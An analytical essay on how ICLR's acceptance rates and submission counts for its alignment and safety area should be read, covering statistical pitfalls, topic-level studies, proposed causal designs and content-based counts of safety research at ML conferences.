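ICLR's retrospective reports 5,355 acceptances among 13,763 decisions, but its 27.4% acceptance rate is a share of all 19,525 valid submissions. As a share of decisions, the rate would be 38.9%.

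An acceptance rate that includes withdrawn papers is a better guide to an author's chances at the deadline, because ICLR would probably have rejected most of those papers. In 2026 their average review score was 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones.

Counting withdrawn papers in the acceptance rate is also safer for comparing areas. Suppose two areas each receive 100 papers and ICLR accepts 27 in each. Authors withdraw 15 papers from the first area and 35 from the second. Among the papers that remain, the rates are 27/85, or 32%, and 27/65, or 42%. The second area's rate is ten points higher only because its authors withdrew more papers.

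Some studies calculate acceptance rates from different sets of papers. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rate of 38.9% for 2017 to 2025, but includes only papers with a recorded final decision. Comparing that figure with an acceptance rate based on all of an area's submissions would make the area seem to do worse than it does.

### The alignment and safety area's rate

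ICLR does not appear to publish acceptance rates by primary area. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares human decisions with a language model's rankings, gives the clearest figure. It reports that ICLR 2024 accepted 30% of the papers in its area for societal considerations, which then covered fairness, safety and privacy.

The data count papers withdrawn after the release of reviews as rejected. By that count, the conference accepted 2,235 of 7,158 papers, or 31.2%, so the area's acceptance rate was about one percentage point below average. It would have seemed ten points below if compared with the 39.7% acceptance rate among decided papers.

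The same study reports a 25% acceptance rate for the area in 2023, compared with 32.1% for the whole conference on the same basis. That gap is much larger, but the area may have included different kinds of papers that year, since ICLR's 2023 call also listed interpretability and explainability under the societal heading.

| ICLR | Area's rate | Conference rate on a similar basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25% | 32% |
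| 2024 | 30% | 31% |
| 2025 | Unconfirmed | 32% |
| 2026 | Unconfirmed, perhaps about 30% | 27% |

The 2026 acceptance rate is a rough estimate. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root counted 1,512 submissions in the area, or 7.7% of those analyzed. OpenReview's records list 755 accepted papers in the area for 2025 and 2026 combined, about 8.3% of all accepted papers in those years. If the area's share of accepted papers was the same in both years, ICLR accepted about 446 papers in the area in 2026, or 29.5% of the 1,512 submissions.

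The area's share of accepted papers may well have differed between 2025 and 2026. It would have had to fall from 9.4% to 7.6% for the area's 2026 acceptance rate to equal the conference's 27%. For a rate of 22%, it would have had to fall from 11.4% to 6.2%, which is hard to believe for a subject that was attracting so much work. The area's 2026 acceptance rate was probably about the same as the conference's, or slightly higher. ICLR has not yet announced its 2027 decisions.

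Small gaps like the one in 2024 could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many papers the area had. With 400 papers and an acceptance rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, several times the gap. The seven-point gap in 2023 would be hard to attribute to chance if the area had more than about 150 papers.

An area's acceptance rate can also change quickly. At ICLR, the rate for learning on graphs was 4.9 percentage points above the conference average in 2024 and 5.9 points below it in 2026. An author who chose that area in 2026 because of its 2024 rate could have been misled.

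### A study of 146 topics

The figures on graphs come from the largest study of the question, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. A different team matched papers to reviewers for NeurIPS 2024.

The researchers used software to group papers with similar titles and abstracts, then turned each group's keywords into search patterns and counted a paper under every topic it matched. These topics are separate from primary areas, so two papers on the same subject count towards the same topic even if their authors chose different primary areas. The main analysis uses the 146 topics with at least 250 papers and at least 30 near the borderline.

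ICLR accepted 30.4% of the papers studied by Xu and colleagues, who excluded those withdrawn with fewer than three reviews. The rate ranged by topic from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from images. The researchers tested each of the 146 topics against the overall rate, and 59 differed at the usual 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. Under the strictest correction for running so many tests, 19 still differed.

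Part of the variation in acceptance rates comes from the reviewers. After review scores were adjusted for differences between years, papers on the 20 topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 5.11, and papers on the 20 topics with the lowest rates averaged 4.49.

### Acceptance at equal scores

The study's main claim is that acceptance rates differ by topic even among papers with the same average score. The table shows these rates for papers within 0.125 points of each score. The last column compares the groups of 20 topics.

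| Average score | All papers | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics | Gap between groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 7 points |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% | 9 points |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% | 13 points |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% | 21 points |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% | 12 points |

These gaps overstate how differently ICLR treats a typical pair of topics. The comparison behind the 21-point gap is circular, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They put topics in the low group because ICLR had accepted few of the papers on them, so the group was bound to include topics whose papers were accepted less often than others with the same score. Picking the five highest and five lowest topics exaggerates the differences in a similar way.

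The table also pools six years of scores without adjusting them. The average score of all submissions fell from 5.12 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026, so a 5.0 was slightly below average in 2025 but well above average in 2026. The study counts 34 papers in 2025 on test-time scaling, which means giving a model more computation while it answers, and 323 in 2026. Most of that topic's papers with a 5.0 therefore come from 2026, when 5.0 was a good score. This would make the topic look favored even if area chairs treated every subject alike.

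In 2026 alone, the differences were much smaller. At a score of about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between the topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points.

Much of that could be noise. Suppose every topic had 80 papers at that score, each paper belonged to only one topic, and the true acceptance rate was 50% for every topic. Chance alone would produce a median gap of about 5 points and a gap between the percentiles of about 14 points. With 150 papers per topic, the gaps would be about 4 and 10 points.

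A test of all the topics together gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues first predicted each decision from the paper's score, using a separate curve for each year, and then added the 146 topics to the model. The topics improved the predictions, with a test statistic of 180.4. If topics added no information, the statistic would average 146 and would be this high about 3% of the time. Topics therefore seem to matter at equal scores, but the evidence is modest for a sample of 48,800 papers.

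The researchers also estimated a threshold for each topic. They fitted the curve

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × score))

and solved for the score at which a paper has an even chance, which is −β₀/β₁. The threshold ranged from 4.94 for papers on step-by-step reasoning by language models to 5.75 for papers on activation functions, a basic component of neural networks. These scores are adjusted for differences between years, so the problem with pooling affects them less.

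In one of the study's checks, knowing a paper's primary area improved predictions of its outcome even after the researchers accounted for year and score. This is the closest evidence on whether the area affects acceptance, but they report only a significance test, without the size or direction of the effect for each area.

Xu and colleagues tried several explanations for the differences:

- **Expertise.** If stricter topics had more expert reviewers, those reviewers should report more confidence. They did not.
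- **Scoring habits.** Putting every area's scores on a common scale left 79% of the variation in acceptance rates.
- **Growth.** Areas that grew faster did not see larger falls in acceptance, as they would if growth simply brought in weak papers.

These results rule out only simple versions of each explanation, partly because reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of their expertise. The researchers object that ICLR uses one scale for all subjects without checking that a given score means the same thing in each. They do not claim that papers with equal scores are equally good, or that area chairs are wrong to treat topics differently.

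The 2026 scores also don't reflect the authors' responses, because ICLR reset them after the leak to their values before the responses. But ICLR asked the new area chairs to infer how the discussion would have ended, so they could give credit for a persuasive response. If authors in some topics respond more effectively, those topics will have higher acceptance rates at equal scores. Xu and colleagues' result held after they adjusted for the number and length of replies, but those measures don't show whether a reply was convincing.

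### Where safety, privacy and fairness fall

Xu and colleagues do not discuss any safety, privacy or fairness topic by name. The closest topic they give figures for in the text is reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. ICLR accepted 28.7% of 108 such papers in 2026, close to the average of 28.5% as the study calculates it. In 2025 it accepted 41.0%, but there were only 39 such papers.

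Xu and colleagues call ICLR's 2024 societal area one of the most disadvantaged, but they give no acceptance rate for it and caution that its unclear definition may partly explain the disadvantage. Their description is hard to reconcile with the near-average rate that Zhang and colleagues report for the same year. They could both be right if "disadvantaged" refers to acceptance at equal scores and the area's papers scored well, but Xu and colleagues don't explain which measure they mean.

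Some subjects within the area do seem to fare badly. BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title Achieve a 45%*, a repost of a keyword analysis, gives these acceptance rates for ICLR 2026, when the conference rate was 27.4%:

| Search term | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| security | 16.3% |
| federated | 16.0% |
| backdoor | 13.5% |
| poison | 10.8% |

The article doesn't give the number of papers behind each rate, and many of those papers may also have been in other areas. Binyan Xu, the topic study's first author, seems to have built the search tool, which uses the same Paper Copilot data, so the two analyses aren't independent. Still, all four rates are far below average, so research on attacks and on distributed training probably had a lower acceptance rate than the rest of ICLR in 2026, whichever area authors chose.

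### When a language model ranks the papers

Zhang and colleagues reported their area rates in order to test a different way of reviewing. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model, two ICLR papers at a time and asked it to choose the better one. They did this three million times for each year's papers. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gave each paper i a quality score βᵢ such that

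P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

The system ranked all the papers by this score and accepted the top ones. In several areas, its choices differed sharply from those of ICLR's human reviewers and chairs.

| Area | Humans, 2024 | Model, 2024 | Humans, 2023 | Model, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% | 25% | 51% |
| Robotics | 32% | 56% | 36% | 53% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% | 43% | 10% |

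The study gives little support for reading the first row as a sign that human reviewers undervalue safety and fairness. The model favored applied areas in general, and the researchers suggest that its training data may contain a lot of practical material. They also suspect that it had trouble following mathematics, a weakness that newer models have largely overcome. The model's instructions to consider practical implications, which theory papers often lack, may also have contributed.

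The model's decisions also didn't match human decisions much more than chance would predict. It accepted 41% of the papers that people had accepted in 2024, while picking the same number of papers at random would have included 31%. Two independent human committees at NeurIPS 2021 did only somewhat better, agreeing on 48%.

The papers the model chose averaged 20.0 citations, about the same as the 19.4 for the papers people chose. When the researchers made the model accept as many papers from each area as people had, its average fell to 19.0. The model's selections therefore averaged slightly more citations when it could favor applied areas, but citations depend on an area's popularity as well as on the quality of its papers.

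### One area, two acceptance rates

If security papers are accepted less often than alignment papers, the area's overall acceptance rate is a poor estimate of either group's rate. For example, if ICLR accepted 32% of 600 alignment papers and 16% of 400 security papers in the same area, it would accept 192 and 64 papers respectively, or 25.6% of the total. With a conference-wide rate of 27%, the area would appear to slightly reduce a paper's chance of acceptance, even though the rate for alignment papers was five percentage points above the conference's.

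The area's rate also depends on the mix. If a share w of the papers is on alignment, the rate is

32% × w + 16% × (1 − w).

The area's acceptance rate is 25.6% at w = 0.6, equals the conference rate at w = 0.69, and is 28.8% at w = 0.8. If half the security papers moved to another area the following year, the area would go from seeming to lower a paper's chance of acceptance to seeming to have no effect or raise it slightly, even if ICLR treated every paper as before.

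The area's overall rate is therefore not a useful guide to an alignment paper's chances. Even the 32% doesn't show that submitting there helped, because alignment papers might do equally well if submitted under foundation models.

### Why a difference in rates is not an effect

The effect of choosing an area is the difference between what happens to a paper there and what would have happened to the same paper elsewhere. Nobody can observe both. Let Y(s) be 1 if ICLR would accept a paper filed under safety and 0 if not, and let Y(f) be the same for foundation models. Let S and F be the groups of papers that authors actually filed under each. The difference between the two areas' rates is then

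E[Y(s) | S] − E[Y(f) | F] = E[Y(s) − Y(f) | S] + (E[Y(f) | S] − E[Y(f) | F]),

where E[Y(s) | S], for example, is the share of group S that ICLR would accept under safety. The first term on the right is the average effect on the papers filed under safety. The second is the difference that would remain if everyone had chosen foundation models.

Choosing an area can improve a paper's chance of acceptance even if that area has a lower acceptance rate. Suppose ICLR accepts 25% of safety papers and 30% of foundation model papers, but would have accepted only 22% of the safety papers if they had been submitted under foundation models. Choosing safety then raised their chance of acceptance by three percentage points, although the area's acceptance rate is five points lower.

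Acceptance rates could differ between areas for reasons other than the area itself. Jung and colleagues found that papers posted publicly as preprints did consistently better at ICLR, and that quick, detailed replies to reviewers were associated with acceptance for papers with low or borderline scores. If safety researchers post more preprints than others, their area's acceptance rate will look better even if the area itself has no effect. Xu and colleagues also believe that some authors already choose the area label they expect to improve their chances, and those with weak papers may have the most reason to do so.

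Comparing papers with equal scores can miss part of the area's effect on acceptance. Reviewers score a paper after its area is chosen, and the area may affect who reviews it. If safety papers get harsher reviewers, the lower scores are part of the area's effect, and holding scores constant removes that part. The comparison then covers only the chairs' decisions, which may differ between papers with equal scores because chairs also read the papers and the written reviews.

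*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) faced the same difficulty in testing whether ICLR's area chairs favor authors from prestigious institutions. Among borderline papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had acceptance rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. The paper does not treat this gap as proof of bias, because the chairs might have noticed real strengths that the scores did not reflect.

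Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the papers afterwards. If chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected papers from those authors should have done better later. Across 27 comparisons of citations, novelty and other outcomes, they found no reliable sign of this.

A similar test for primary areas would be harder. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each paper's citations with those of other papers from the same field and year. That works for comparing institutions within a field, but it would remove most of the differences between fields. Without this adjustment, papers in popular areas would seem better only because more people work on the subject.

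### Designs that could show an effect

Researchers could compare pairs of very similar papers submitted to different areas, such as two jailbreak defenses, one filed under safety and the other under foundation models. They should match the papers on what existed at the deadline, including the text, the authors' publication records and any preprint, but not on review scores. This would remove many differences between the groups, but the reason two teams chose different areas could also affect whether their papers are accepted. For example, one team may have known the safety literature better.

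With resubmissions, researchers can come closer to comparing the same paper under two areas. They can compare rejected ICLR papers that returned a year later under a new area with those that returned under the old one. Authors usually revise a paper before resubmitting it, though, and those who change the area may also revise more thoroughly. Researchers should at least choose groups with similar first reviews. They could also check whether reviewers complained less about relevance after the switch, as one would expect if the old area was a bad fit.

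A change in the form list affects many authors at once, for reasons unrelated to any one paper. ICLR most likely added "alignment" to its safety heading for the 2025 conference. Researchers could compare acceptance rates for alignment papers before and after the change with those for similar papers on language models:

effect = (alignment after − alignment before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

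As an example with invented figures, if the acceptance rate for alignment papers rose from 30% to 33% after the change while the rate for comparison papers fell from 32% to 31%, the estimated effect would be 3 − (−1) = 4 percentage points. Researchers would have to identify alignment papers from their text, because the change also affected which papers authors submitted to the area. The main obstacle is that ICLR seems to have added the area for foundation models at the same time, so the estimate would combine the effects of both changes. Interest in alignment was also growing, and the papers may have changed, which could also affect the estimate.

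The most convincing way to test whether the area affects acceptance is to assign it at random. The submission form could let authors name two areas that suit their paper equally well, such as safety and interpretability for a probe that detects deception, and ICLR could then choose one at random before bidding starts. The papers sent to each area would be alike on average in everything else, including quality. The result would apply only to papers that fit two areas, but those are the ones whose authors have a real choice.

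With an acceptance rate of about 27%, such an experiment would need about 1,200 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and about 3,400 to detect a difference of three. The whole alignment and safety area had 1,512 submissions in 2026, so ICLR might have to combine several pairs of areas or several years. Comparing review scores instead of decisions would require fewer papers, because scores carry more information about each paper.

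In a smaller experiment, ICLR could randomly assign each paper with a borderline score to an area chair from one of two suitable areas. This would test whether the chair's field matters when reviews don't settle the decision, but not whether the area affects who reviews the paper. Ibrahim and colleagues count a paper as borderline if its score is within half a standard deviation of the score that gives a 50% chance of acceptance, and 3,613 papers met that definition in 2025.

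### What NeurIPS's records leave out

Outsiders can't apply most of these designs to NeurIPS, or even calculate its acceptance rates by area. The main track accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025, but to calculate the rate for one area, outsiders would need to know how many papers in it were rejected, and few authors agree to make their rejected papers public.

Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their study on NeurIPS 2024, which had about 15,650 submissions. They found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, so 94% of the papers in the sample were accepted. They drew no conclusion from it, and it remains unknown whether NeurIPS has similar differences between topics.

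The missing papers could also distort comparisons between areas. Suppose NeurIPS accepts 50 of 200 submissions in each of two areas. If authors release 10% of the rejected papers in the first area and 2% in the second, outsiders will see 15 rejections in the first and 3 in the second. The apparent acceptance rates will be 77% and 94%, although the true rate is 25% in both.

This also prevents outsiders from studying the effect of the NeurIPS 2026 call, which dropped the heading that named safety. They could compare the number of accepted safety papers in 2025 and 2026, but they couldn't tell whether a drop came from more rejections or fewer submissions.

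NeurIPS could solve much of the problem by releasing the number of submissions and acceptances in each area, which would not require publishing rejected papers. Xu and colleagues urge conferences to go further and publish acceptance rates for each area at each score. In small areas, NeurIPS would need to combine neighboring scores so that nobody could identify individual papers.

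## What the area shows and hides about the size of the field

The number of papers in ICLR's alignment and safety area shows only how many teams thought that heading suited their paper best, so it can stay flat while safety research grows.

### Submissions from 2024 to 2027

The best count for 2024 comes from Liang's (2026) dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. It lists the number of ICLR 2024 papers in each primary area, including 535 in the area for societal considerations. The list is part of the study of ChatGPT in peer reviews mentioned earlier.

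The 20 areas in Liang's list add up to 7,304 papers, the total number of submissions that year. The area's 535 papers therefore include those that authors later withdrew or that ICLR desk-rejected, and they made up 7.3% of submissions.

For 2026, the forum post by root lists 1,512 papers in the area, or 7.7% of the 19,658 analyzed. The post is unreliable on the number of reviewers, which it puts at about 100,000, while a fact sheet from ICLR (2026) lists 21,674. But its percentages match its counts, and its total is within 1% of the others published for that year. If its count for the area is right, the area grew 2.8-fold in two years while the conference grew 2.7-fold.

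| ICLR | All submissions | In the area | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,304 | 535 | 7.3% |
| 2025 | 11,672 | Unconfirmed, perhaps 850 to 1,000 | Unconfirmed |
| 2026 | 19,658 | 1,512 | 7.7% |
| 2027 | About 60,000 (informal) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The 2025 range comes from two rough estimates. The first assumes that the area's share of submissions was between its 2024 and 2026 values, which gives about 850 to 900 submissions. The second uses the area's share of accepted papers, which was about 8.3% for 2025 and 2026 combined. If the share was the same in 2025 alone, the area had about 309 accepted papers, which implies about 975 submissions at the conference's acceptance rate. Anyone could get an exact count from OpenReview's records.

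The only total available for 2027 is an informal one that Hiemstra posted. At 7.7% of that total, the area would have about 4,600 papers, more than ICLR's largest area had in 2026. But ICLR's new submission limits could have changed the shares. ICLR allows "new authors", people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field, only one paper each. A subject that attracts many newcomers would lose more papers to this rule than an established one, even if interest in it was still growing.

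Like acceptance rates, the area's shares are comparable across years only if the denominator counts the same kind of papers each year. Dividing the 1,512 submissions by the 13,763 papers that received a decision would give 11.0% and make it look as if the area's share had grown by half since 2024.

Submission counts are also an increasingly poor measure of research effort. The 2027 program chairs warned that generative AI lets people who don't know a field produce something that looks like a research paper, according to a news report on ICLR's first reviews. In 2026, ICLR found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers and desk-rejected those in which people had confirmed the problem, but the totals still include such papers.

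### A flat share in a changing list

Between 2024 and 2026, ICLR added an area for foundation or frontier models, which immediately became the largest. The table compares it with some other areas, using counts from Liang and root.

| Area | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation or frontier models | No such area | 3,962 (20.2%) |
| Alignment and safety | 535 (7.3%) | 1,512 (7.7%) |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 271 (3.7%) | 1,496 (7.6%) |
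| Generative models | 777 (10.6%) | 1,841 (9.4%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 654 (9.0%) | 1,291 (6.6%) |
| Interpretability | 212 (2.9%) | 689 (3.5%) |

Alignment and safety's share of papers rose slightly, and it went from the sixth largest area to the fourth. Its share would have fallen to about 5.8% if the new area had taken papers from all the others in proportion to their size. Among papers outside the new area, its share grew from 7.3% to 9.6%.

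This suggests that the subjects in the area were growing, but the area's heading was also reworded, which makes the counts harder to compare. In 2024 the form did not mention alignment. Some researchers working on preference training may have chosen reinforcement learning that year, then switched to the safety area once its heading included their subject. The new wording would have added papers to the safety area while the foundation models area took others from it, and the counts show only the net change.

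### Classifying 55,794 papers by content

The alternative is to ignore the areas and classify papers by what they are about. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

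- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety research. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how centrally the paper addresses safety.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
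|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The post describes this as a 25-fold increase in safety's share, but that figure depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. With so few papers, chance alone could plausibly have produced a count anywhere from 4 to 17, which would put the increase between about 13-fold and 55-fold. The rise since 2023, about 5.5-fold, is measured from a much more reliable baseline.

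Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 and red teaming with 286. Some subjects that safety researchers discuss often are almost absent. The model found nine papers on control, which means preventing harm from models that developers can't trust, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it.

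### How far to trust the labels

The project team revised the model's instructions until they considered its classifications fair. They do not report checking the labels against human readers' labels, so the error rate is unknown. They have published their code, the rubric and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so others can look for mistakes.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, built its classifier for safety research from human labels. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology labeled articles as safety research or not, refining the definition as they went. ETO set some of these articles aside for validation, so the classifier's disagreement with people can be measured, though people can also disagree about what safety is.

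The model in the LessWrong project labeled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety research, so it can't have wrongly included more than 0.3% of that year's papers. The rate of wrong inclusions may be higher for recent papers, because many more of them use the vocabulary of alignment. If a fifth of the 2026 papers were borderline cases and the model wrongly included a tenth of those, they would account for 2 of the 8.3 percentage points.

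Most borderline cases probably involve the two largest subdomains, which together make up 48% of the safety papers. The model had to separate interpretability, which can count as safety, from explainability, which is in another class. It also had to classify new ways of training on preferences as either alignment or just ways to make a model more useful. Moving either boundary would change the total considerably.

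The definition may also exaggerate the trend. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, yet the model classified only 26 papers as safety papers in 2020, when many researchers were already studying attacks on image classifiers. It must have left out most of that work, presumably because the safety class is about frontier models and misalignment. With a definition written in 2019, the count for that year would probably have been higher and the growth since then slower.

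More detailed categories would make it easier to see what is being counted, though they would not settle these questions. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a similar project, objected that "adversarial robustness" was too broad and suggested splitting it by type of jailbreak.

### Why the two counts differ

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of accepted papers classified as safety by their content doubled, while the area's share of ICLR submissions hardly changed. The first figure covers three conferences and the second only ICLR, which could explain part of the difference, but the LessWrong post reports that the three have similar shares of safety papers.

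The area's share of accepted papers is too close to its share of submissions to explain why one trend is flat and the other doubles. It had 8.3% of ICLR's accepted papers in 2025 and 2026 combined and 7.7% of submissions in 2026.

The two counts differ mainly because they cover different papers. ICLR's area includes fairness and privacy, while the LessWrong project puts fairness in a separate class and has no privacy subdomain under safety. Of the project's safety papers, 28% are on interpretability, which has its own area at ICLR. Other safety papers in the project are in ICLR's areas for foundation models, reinforcement learning, or datasets and benchmarks.

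In 2026 the two shares are close, at 7.7% and 8.3%, but they may cover different papers. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers, with 77 in the safety area and 83 on safety by content. Anywhere from 0 to 77 papers could be in both groups. If 40 are, then 37 papers in the area are about something else, and 43 safety papers are in other areas. Someone who browsed only the safety area would miss more than half of the safety research.

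Either or both of two changes could explain the different trends. Within the area, papers on language model safety may have replaced work on fairness and privacy. If, for example, 30% of the area's papers were on safety by content in 2024 and 60% in 2026, those papers would have risen from 2.2% to 4.6% of all submissions, with almost no change in the area's total share. The growth may also have been mostly in other areas, especially foundation models.

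Researchers could find out by adding primary areas to the project's data, which already link each safety paper to its OpenReview page. For each year they would calculate two shares:

- precision, the share of the area's papers that are on safety by content
- recall, the share of safety papers whose authors chose the area.

Rising precision would mean that safety papers made up a larger share of the area, and falling recall would mean that a larger share of safety papers were in other areas. If both stayed constant from year to year, the number of papers in the area would be a good index of the field's growth, even though it differed from the field's actual size. The comparison would cover only accepted papers unless someone also classified the rejected ones, which are public at ICLR.

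### Papers and people

The number of safety papers is also a poor guide to how many people think of themselves as safety researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full texts of safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers it could retrieve had such a link. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

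These figures are minimums, because the search covered only a fixed list of organizations and, by the team's estimate, missed about 10% of affiliations. Even so, most of the recent growth must have come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers of any organization on the list, but only 48. Google DeepMind led 42 and had at least one author on 107.

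The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where the team believes much safety research appears. The team therefore presents its results as a measure of how far safety has become part of mainstream machine learning. A count based on primary submission areas could measure no more than this, and it does so less well than the team's count.

### Where people come across the area

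ICLR's primary areas are easy to find online, both on OpenReview and in Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, whose list of papers has a "Session/Area" filter. A student looking for alignment research could start with this filter, but would also get papers on fairness and federated learning and would miss most interpretability research.

It is unconfirmed whether ICLR or NeurIPS uses primary areas to group posters or talks. AAAI gives its alignment track a place in the program, so even attendees who know nothing about submission areas can see safety listed as a subject. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists a session called "Safety, Oversight, and Governance of Advanced AI Systems", held in its own room on the morning of January 22, 2026. In one hour, its talks covered incident reporting, manipulative design in chatbots and a way to probe a model's internal activity for signs of alignment.

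ICLR's official statistics, in its 2026 fact sheet and *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), include the numbers of submissions, reviewers and chairs, and the countries participants came from, but no figures by subject area.

Awards do not depend on the area either. ICLR chose its 2025 outstanding papers from 36 that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally highly. One of the three winners, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, was in the alignment and safety area. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets past those words can often get the rest of the answer. The paper had an average review score of 9.5 out of 10 and would have been a strong candidate in any area. Neither of the two winners in 2026 was about safety.

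Conferences also cover safety outside their submission areas, in keynotes and workshops. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a keynote at ICLR 2025 on the risks of AI agents. The ICLR 2026 workshops included one on the safety and security of agents and another on fairness in alignment.

Nobody appears to have shown that a primary area affects hiring or funding. The closest evidence on reviewer recruitment is a shortage of reviewers for bandits at NeurIPS 2024, but the team that found it did not report whether NeurIPS then recruited more. In principle, an area with 1,512 submissions gives the program chairs a strong reason to look for more safety reviewers. A shortage of those reviewers would be harder to see if the papers were spread across ten areas.

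### Legitimacy and separation

One argument for naming safety in a submission area is that it makes the subject respectable. A doctoral student can show a skeptical supervisor that a leading conference lists alignment next to optimization and learning theory, and a department that wants to hire in the field can point to the same list. No one is known to have made this argument in print, at least about ICLR's area, and no one has tested it.

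The timing suggests that naming the area did not have a large effect on growth. Safety's share of accepted papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Authors submitted all of the 2024 papers before September 2024, when ICLR most likely added "alignment" to its form. The share was also similar at the three conferences, although they described the subject differently. A more likely cause is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave researchers a new kind of system to study and made its failures a public concern. A named area may still have helped some researchers and contributed to the growth.

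The opposite worry is that a separate area isolates safety from the rest of machine learning. People who build language models might treat safety as someone else's subject if all the papers on it were in a different section. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar danger between ethics and safety, in which groups share a venue but talk past each other. No one is known to have made this argument about safety and mainstream research either.

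The evidence suggests that safety research is not very isolated. Most of its recent growth at these conferences came from outside the safety organizations, and its largest subdomain falls under a different primary area at ICLR. But this shows only that many kinds of researchers work on safety. Showing that people who train frontier models read the results would require data on citations or on what developers adopt.

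A third argument is that a broad heading lets other work pass as safety research. A team with a routine method for making chatbots more helpful can call it alignment, submit it under that area and benefit from the subject's standing. The LessWrong team mention a related problem with their own count, which can include papers on narrow topics only vaguely connected to realistic risks. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and people sometimes judged it inconsistently.

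This is a bigger problem for people who rely on the counts than for the conference. ICLR's heading covers five subjects, including fairness, so a fairness paper belongs in the area. But a funder who counted all 1,512 submissions as research on preventing AI catastrophes could wrongly conclude that a neglected subject, such as control, already had enough researchers.

### When NeurIPS leaves out the word

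The NeurIPS 2026 call has no topic for safety, so unless the submission form has a more specific entry, nobody can track safety research at NeurIPS by area from 2025 to 2026. Counting the papers under "Socio-technical aspects of AI" instead would leave out most technical safety work.

The omission is weak evidence of how much safety research NeurIPS received or wanted, because the conference also dropped most other specific subjects from the call. If the argument about legitimacy is right, the 2026 list may have encouraged newcomers less than earlier lists did, but there is no evidence that any stayed away.

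The change does not affect a content count, which uses only titles and abstracts. Once someone has classified the NeurIPS 2026 papers, they can compare safety's share with the 8.3% at ICLR and ICML that year. A much lower share would be worth investigating, but the wording would be only one possible cause. Safety researchers might also have moved to the widened Evaluations and Datasets track, which would lower a count limited to the main track.
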